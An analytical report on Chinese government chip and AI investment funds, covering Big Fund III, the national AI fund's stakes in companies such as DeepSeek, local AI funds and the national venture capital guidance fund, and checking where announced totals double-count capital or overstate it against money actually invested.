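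Huaxin Dingxin paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, whose main assets are designs for image-processing and display circuits, and bought 18 percent of the packaging company Anhui Juhe Microelectronics. Among its AI investments, ijiwei lists YunSilicon, which makes networking chips, and two developers of AI processors, TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin. TrendForce does not name the sub-fund behind the three AI deals. It could be the national AI fund, which had already invested in another chip developer, Shanghai Oriental Chip Computing. In that case, the deals would appear in counts of both chip and AI investment.

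TrendForce's account gives prices for only two deals, Piotech Jianke and Tiansui Xinyuan. Together they come to 750 million yuan, or 0.2 percent of Big Fund III's capital. Including the other deals would raise the total, but the dozen or so deals so far are weak evidence of how the fund will spend the rest of its capital.

High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to feed data quickly to AI processors, is not one of ijiwei's three categories, but the fund is linked to it through Piotech Jianke, whose machines can help make it. Interest in it predates 2026. When the fund launched in May 2024, Chan, in *China Big Fund kicks off 3rd phase capital support*, expected it to favour AI computing and high-bandwidth memory, and analysts cited by Chinascope expected it to favour memory.

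Phase III differs more clearly from the earlier phases. Phase I put most of its money into chip factories and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* describes phase III as more cautious and more focused on the points where China depends on foreign suppliers. It also reports, citing Caixin, that the first two phases were selling holdings in 2026. The Big Fund is therefore taking money out of some chip companies while phase III puts money into others, so phase III's investments alone overstate the fund's net investment.

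### The national AI fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund was registered on 17 January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Big Fund III, the sole limited partner, committed 60 billion yuan. The manager, Guozhi Investment, a state-backed private equity firm in Shanghai, accounts for the other 60 million yuan, or 0.1 percent.

Zhang Jianhua, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, described the fund at a conference in Shenzhen that April. It has a 13-year term and will invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. The Star reports that he singled out embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) says the fund would "invest early, invest small".

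Because Big Fund III provides almost all the money, the two headline sizes overlap.

| Step | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Big Fund III | 344.00 |
| National AI fund | 60.06 |
| Simple total | 404.06 |
| Subtract Big Fund III's money in the AI fund | 60.00 |
| Total without double counting | 344.06 |

The simple total is 17 percent too high. Adding Guotou Jixin's 71 billion yuan would raise it to 475 billion, but the AI fund's manager and the other investors in Guotou Jixin have together contributed only about 0.13 billion. Each sub-fund's total capital is therefore almost equal to what Big Fund III put in. Other investors can still join when a sub-fund buys into a company. Piotech Jianke, for example, sought up to 1.04 billion yuan, of which Guotou Jixin was to supply less than half.

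The AI fund draws on all 19 shareholders of Big Fund III. In proportion to their stakes, about 10.5 billion of its 60 billion yuan comes from the Finance Ministry and 19.9 billion from the six banks. The overlap is easier to miss because the Finance Ministry's stake in Big Fund III is also 60 billion yuan, and Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, wrote that the finance and industry ministries had jointly established the AI fund. A reader could easily conclude that the Finance Ministry paid for it.

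Zhangxinyue also wrote that Big Fund III had "injected the full 60 billion yuan" by April 2025. The 60 billion was more likely a commitment, because injecting that much would have required Big Fund III's own shareholders to pay in at least 17 percent of their ten-year commitments less than a year after the fund registered.

### What the AI fund has bought

On 19 October 2026, an industry ministry official told a press conference that the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but he did not name them or give a total.

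Outside counts of the national AI fund's investments vary. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) found three disclosed direct investments, all in developers of large AI models. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab known for its open models, and 1.4 billion yuan into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou. It also joined a funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. The fund may not have transferred the Kling money immediately, because TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported at the start of September that the company had signed agreements with the fund.

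A longer list appears in Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a repost from 战投观察 (Zhantou Guancha), a Chinese outlet that follows strategic investment. The list draws on company-registry records and press reports and includes about 16 deals, with about 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed investment. The additions include the security company Chaitin, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the robot makers DeepRobotics and Galbot. Caixin's count of three almost certainly leaves out some of the fund's investments, since TrendForce had identified the stake in Shanghai Oriental Chip Computing in January.

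The 5.4 billion is 9 percent of the fund's capital after 21 months. It is probably a minimum, because some stakes have no public price. The pace is less alarming than the idle money auditors found in earlier funds, because a fund with a 13-year term would normally spread its purchases over several years, and nobody has shown that the AI fund has the remaining 91 percent in its bank account.

The choice of companies is harder to reconcile with investing early and small. DeepSeek was valued at 350 billion yuan after the round the fund joined, and Moonshot at 35 billion dollars. The Kling stake of about 1.14 percent implies that the whole business was worth more than 120 billion yuan. These companies could attract private money without the fund's help. The robot makers and the chip developer fit the stated purpose better, but the largest disclosed sums went to other companies.

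Sina compares the AI fund with two older state investors in AI. The China Internet Investment Fund, set up in 2017, has a planned size of 100 billion yuan but paid-in capital of only 30.1 billion. It has backed 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI, and 36 of its holdings have gone public. The other is a 26 billion yuan fund run by the state-owned phone company China Mobile, which has made about 43 of its 58 investments in AI, quantum technology and robotics. The three portfolios overlap, with all three funds invested in Galbot, for instance, so adding up their project counts would count some companies more than once.

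### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

In June 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 7.4 billion dollars, in its first external funding round (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). The round equalled more than four fifths of the national AI fund's total capital.

The AI fund invested 980 million yuan, less than 2 percent of the round, for 0.28 percent of DeepSeek. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) lists the founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the main backers, along with the internet companies Tencent, NetEase and JD.com and entities linked to the battery maker CATL. A month before the round closed, The Information had reported that Liang planned to make the largest investment himself. Big Fund III appears to have invested indirectly, through the AI fund, so listing a separate contribution from it would count the 980 million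 yuan twice.

In October DeepSeek sought another round of funding. Global Times, citing *Shanghai Securities News*, reported on 22 October that the company had doubled its target from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan, with Tencent and CATL among the largest prospective investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* later put the round at nearly 16 billion dollars. The two rounds total about 150 billion yuan, which is two and a half times the AI fund's capital and more than 40% of Big Fund III's.

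The Information reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the October round, but its public summary does not name them. Global Times mentions neither the AI fund nor Big Fund III. It is therefore unconfirmed whether either fund invested in October, and how much.

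## Local AI funds and the national venture capital guidance fund, 2025 to 2026

Chinese cities had AI funds years before the central government did. Some cities now advertise sums far larger than the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan, but each city publishes a different kind of figure.

| Place | Amount, billion yuan | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 1,000 | Target for a group of industry funds by the end of 2026 |
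| Shanghai | Over 50 | Investments that three funds of funds had decided on by spring 2026 |
| Optics Valley, Wuhan | 18 | Planned size of four funds of funds |

Shenzhen's trillion figure comes from a plan by the city's financial regulator (深圳市地方金融管理局, *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）*, 2025). The figure covers the city's "20+8" programme of emerging and future industries, so only an unknown share of it is for AI.

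Optics Valley, a technology district in Wuhan, plans funds of 5 billion yuan each for optoelectronics, chips and future industries, and 3 billion for health. The four total 18 billion yuan, and none is specifically for AI. According to National Business Daily's *一周产业基金* (2026), the district hopes to have new funds worth at least 100 billion yuan by 2030 and to bring about more than 300 billion yuan of investment. A headline could cite any of these three totals, and the largest is about 17 times the smallest.

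Shanghai's figure is the closest to actual spending. The city's three funds of funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI, had "invested" about 41 billion yuan by late January 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Three months later, GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the accumulated investment decisions of the three leading* (2026) put their total investment decisions at over 50 billion yuan, including 8.2 billion in the first quarter. Subtracting that quarter leaves about 42 billion at the end of 2025, so the 41 billion was probably also a total of decisions, some of which the funds had not yet paid for. Almost all of the 8.2 billion was for sub-funds, not companies.

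### Shanghai's 4.9 yuan for every yuan

On 26 January 2026 the three Shanghai funds named 17 sub-funds that they intended to back, out of 53 applicants.

| Field | Sub-funds | Planned city money, billion yuan | Leverage | Total size, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 | 1.40 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Biomedicine | 7 | 1.74 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| AI | 6 | 1.57 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| All | 17 | 4.71 | 4.9 | 22.9 |

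The size given for each field is the city's money multiplied by the leverage. Under the plan, the city would supply about a fifth of the 22.89 billion yuan and other investors the remaining 18.18 billion. Each yuan from the city would therefore come with 3.9 yuan from other investors, for a total of 4.9.

We can't tell from the ratio whether the city's money attracted the rest. The leverage would be the same whether a manager found the 18 billion yuan before applying or only because Shanghai had joined. The other investors may also include state firms, or other guidance funds that count the same sub-fund in their own leverage.

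The Shanghai government also credits the three funds with "leveraging nearly 200 billion yuan in social capital" from their 41 billion. If the 200 billion is all outside money, the leverage is 5.9. If it is the total size of the sub-funds, the leverage is 4.9, the same as in January's selection. The second reading seems more likely and would put the outside money at about 160 billion.

Shanghai expects much of this money to stay in the city. The AI sub-funds had identified 44 possible projects there. The four chip sub-funds had identified 41, worth more than 3 billion yuan, over twice the 1.4 billion the city planned to put in. Local investment on that scale would give Shanghai a good reason to contribute even if the funds' returns are poor.

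### How well did government funds choose AI companies?

The best evidence on this covers the years before the current funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, combined two commercial databases of investments with China's company registry. They started from 1,863 government funds and followed the money through up to four layers of ownership, because 73 percent of it went into other funds first. This let them link more than 90 percent of the money to companies that make goods or services. The final dataset has 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

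One paper found that government funds put 184 billion dollars into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This was 23 percent of their total investment, only slightly more than the 21 percent that private venture funds put into AI.

"AI company" is a broad category here. Beraja and colleagues searched the descriptions of business that companies file when they register, and their keywords included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". The search produced 1.4 million companies. (A summary by Stanford's China centre, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, has the money going to all 1.4 million, but fewer than 1 percent of them received any.)

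The study describes its 912 billion dollar figure in two ways. The introduction gives it as the amount the funds invested over a decade, and the data section gives it as their total capital. At 7 yuan to the dollar, it is about 6.4 trillion yuan, very close to the 6.44 trillion that investors had committed to 2,023 industry and venture guidance funds by 2024, according to the credit-rating firm Lianhe Ratings' *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026). The dates and the sets of funds differ, but the match suggests that the 912 billion is closer to committed capital than to money spent. If it is a sum of the funds' capital, it also counts some money twice, since government funds invest in one another.

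To judge the funds' choices, Beraja and colleagues counted the AI software that each company produced before and after it received money. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much as those backed by government funds. Afterwards, the government-backed companies' output grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total because they had started from a higher level.

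Companies backed by government funds from their own region had similar records beforehand to companies backed by outside government funds, but produced significantly more software by 2023. The same was true of private funds, which suggests that local knowledge helps any investor. Private funds are concentrated on the rich coast, while government funds are spread across the country, and some poorer provinces have a larger share of the government fund money than of the AI companies. Zero2IPO complained in 2019 about AI funds in places with few AI companies. Beraja and colleagues argue that such funds can be useful because they take the place of absent private investors.

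Private investors seem to have followed the government's lead. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private money, 71 percent received government money first. Private investment was also more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly than when the money had come through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. A government stake may be a sign that a company is good, or only that it has official backing and will find it easier to win contracts and permits. Beraja and colleagues cannot separate these two explanations, and they acknowledge that political connections may play a part.

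The 71 percent figure also excludes the 5,508 companies that never attracted private venture money, which made up 57 percent of all the AI companies that government funds backed. Some of them were too young to have attracted any by 2023.

Software output is a limited measure of success because it doesn't capture revenue or profit, and a company with new money can hire programmers whether or not it was a wise investment. Beraja and colleagues want more evidence on whether the innovation was worth the money spent and whether other policies would have produced more.

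### The 2025 rules

In January 2025 the State Council issued its first rules for government investment funds as a whole, mainly to address three faults (State Council, 2025).

Cities have used funds to lure companies from other regions. They would offer to invest in companies that moved there, or require sub-funds to invest some multiple of the city's contribution in local businesses. Governments may no longer set up funds to attract investment. The State Council also encourages them to lower or drop their local investment requirements, but does not require it. Shanghai's lists of local projects a year later show that cities still care where the money is invested.

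The rules also target duplication. In principle, one government may not have two funds for the same industry, but this does not stop many cities from each starting a chip fund. Counties need permission from a higher government to start a fund, and provinces must list the fields that funds should favour. These lists are meant to limit duplication across cities, but each province still has reason to include chips and AI.

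The third fault is that officials fear losses. Those who manage state money can be investigated when an investment fails, so a mature company is a safer choice for them than a start-up. This may help explain the late-stage investing that CSET found. The State Council tells governments not to judge a fund on one project or one year, and encourages them to exempt managers from liability if they followed the rules and did due diligence. Venture funds may have longer evaluation periods and a larger share of government money.

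Some less noticed provisions relate directly to the gap between announced and invested capital. Managers' fees should generally depend on paid-in capital or the amount invested, so a manager gains less from a large fund most of whose announced capital has not been paid in. Finance departments should time their contributions to match a fund's progress, so that money does not sit idle. Local governments may not borrow illegally to fund their share or force state firms or banks to contribute. The ban on forced contributions is hard to check from outside, because the registry does not show whether a state bank joined under pressure.

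Under the national working rules of January 2026, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, provinces may normally change their lists only once a year, and local planning officials must give an opinion on a new fund's investment fields before it starts. Existing funds that overlap should adjust their plans and may merge. New funds must enter a national registration system within 20 working days of receiving their first paid-in money. If the government published those entries, outsiders could tell which funds had received any money.

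### The national venture capital guidance fund

The central government registered its own venture fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, in July 2025 and launched it on 26 December. The fund follows the new rules closely. It has no quotas for investment in particular places, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), and the Finance Ministry will not judge it on the losses of a single project or year.

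The national venture capital guidance fund's 100 billion yuan of central money comes from ultra-long special treasury bonds, 金 (2026) reports in *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创*. The bonds run for decades, which suits a fund with ten years to invest and ten more to sell its holdings, but the state has to repay them even if the start-ups fail.

The money passes through three tiers. A national company holds the 100 billion yuan and invests in three regional funds, for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangdong. Local governments, state firms and financial institutions can also put money into the regional funds. These funds invest at least 80 percent of their money through sub-funds and may invest the rest directly in companies.

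Several limits favour young companies. Sub-funds must put at least 70 percent of their money into seed and early-stage firms, and their average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) adds that the fund gives priority to companies valued below 500 million yuan and caps each investment at 50 million yuan. The national AI fund, by contrast, backed DeepSeek at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, 700 times that priority threshold.

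Xinhua applies the 70 percent share for early-stage firms to the whole fund, but Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, and 金 apply it to the sub-funds. If it applies to the sub-funds, a regional fund that put 80 percent of its money into them would guarantee only 56 percent to early-stage firms. That would still be more than double the early-stage share in the 2018 breakdown that CSET cited, which was roughly 25 percent of investments.

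AI is one of several fields officials named, along with chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and future energy. They published no breakdown of the money by field, so the 100 billion doesn't belong in a total of Chinese AI spending.

### Testing the trillion

Officials and reporters give at least two targets for the fund's total size. Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025) puts it at 1 trillion yuan, including central government money. In GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025), the head of the NDRC speaks of attracting nearly 1 trillion yuan of local and social capital, which would make the total about 1.1 trillion.

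Sources also disagree on the size of the regional funds. At the launch, China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put them at over 50 billion yuan each, while Ouyang wrote that they would exceed 50 billion in total. GMT8 Press reported registry entries from four days earlier that match neither account, with 29.6 billion for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, 47.1 billion for the Yangtze Delta and 45.05 billion for the Greater Bay Area, or about 122 billion in total.

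*创投引导基金增资 3家险资机构“尝鲜”* (刘, 2026), a Securities Times article, largely resolves this discrepancy. The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund did register with 29.646 billion yuan, then raised its registered capital to 50 billion on 28 February 2026. By early March, all three funds had passed 50 billion. The December figure of "over 50 billion each" was therefore a target, and investors committed the rest within about ten weeks.

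The Yangtze Delta fund now has 55.1 billion yuan, so the three funds have at least 155 billion. If they put 80 percent into sub-funds and the rest directly into companies, the sub-funds would get 124 billion and the companies 31 billion. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. The table compares what 600 could hold at the maximum average size with what the goal of 1 trillion would require.

| Billion yuan | 600 sub-funds averaging 1 billion | 1 trillion in total |
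|---|---|---|
| Direct investment by regional funds | 31 | 31 |
| Regional funds' money in sub-funds | 124 | 124 |
| Other investors' money in sub-funds | 476 | 845 |
| Total | 631 | 1,000 |
| Leverage of the regional funds' money in sub-funds | 4.8 | 7.8 |

The sub-funds would still have to attract 845 billion yuan, or about 945 billion if the goal excludes the central money. Under the announced plan, 600 sub-funds at the size limit would bring the total to only 631 billion, and reaching 1 trillion would take about 970. Even adding up the three tiers as if they held separate money (100, 155 and 600 billion) gives only 855 billion. Officials might also count what other investors put into the same companies. That would make the goal much easier to reach, but the total would no longer measure the size of the fund.

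A leverage ratio of 4.8 is realistic as a reported figure, since Shanghai's is almost the same. A ratio of 7.8 would mean that the regional funds supplied, on average, 13 percent of each sub-fund's capital and the managers raised the rest elsewhere.

### Money placed by late 2026

At the launch, the regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies. The first known payment came by March 2026, when the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had contracts with four sub-funds and one company, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026).

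The most recent figures are for the Yangtze Delta fund. 金 reports that by the end of October it had given first-stage approval to 66 sub-funds and 12 direct projects, for a total of 18.5 billion yuan. It had made final decisions on 19 of the sub-funds and 7 of the projects, for 5.6 billion yuan, or 10 percent of the fund's capital. The 18.5 billion almost certainly includes the 5.6 billion, so the two shouldn't be added.

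Ten percent in ten months is about the right pace for a fund with ten years to invest. If the other two funds have moved equally fast, the three together have decided to invest about 16 billion yuan, but that is a guess. The amount that has reached start-ups is unknown. It must be less than the amount decided, because most of the decisions were to invest in sub-funds.

### Who supplies the outside money

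The investors who joined the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund in February included the insurers New China Life, Zhonghui Life and China Re Life. All three belong to the group around China Investment Corporation, the country's sovereign wealth fund, as does CICC Capital, which manages the regional fund. The insurers' money counts as social capital even though it comes from the manager's own group.

Insurers suit long-term funds because they collect premiums decades before they pay many claims, and the State Council's rules encourage them to invest. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan chip fund that China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced in July 2026. China Life's only named partner in the fund is a sister company, so the whole sum appears to come from one state-owned group.

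State banks also provide capital through their equity-investment subsidiaries, which now set up funds with cities. One fund, founded by ICBC and a Chengdu state firm, has invested 723 million yuan in fields including chips and quantum technology, and the partners have registered a second with a target of 2 billion yuan. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports that stricter regulation is pushing weaker private equity firms out of the market and leaving state funds to dominate it.

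Companies in the chip industry also contribute. In June 2026 a group led by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a large memory chipmaker, registered a fund of 3.91 billion yuan in Shanghai. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) lists the main shareholders, and the amounts can be worked out from that list.

| Investor | Share, percent | Commitment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
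| CXMT subsidiary | 30.0 | 1.17 |
| Dongguan Trust | 29.4 | 1.15 |
| SSCI Leading Fund (Shanghai state capital) | 20.0 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba affiliate | 10.2 | 0.40 |
| AMEC, a maker of chip equipment | 7.7 | 0.30 |
| Others | 2.7 | 0.11 |

This fund has a wider mix of investors than Big Fund III, whose 19 investors are all state-owned. Alibaba, with a tenth of the capital, is the most clearly private investor. Trust companies usually invest for clients, so the original source of Dongguan Trust's share is unclear.

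SSCI also manages Shanghai's three funds of funds. If its 780 million yuan comes from one of them, Shanghai can report leverage of exactly 5 on this fund, even though CXMT led the investor group and put in more money. The same 780 million would then appear in both Shanghai's total and the CXMT fund's capital.
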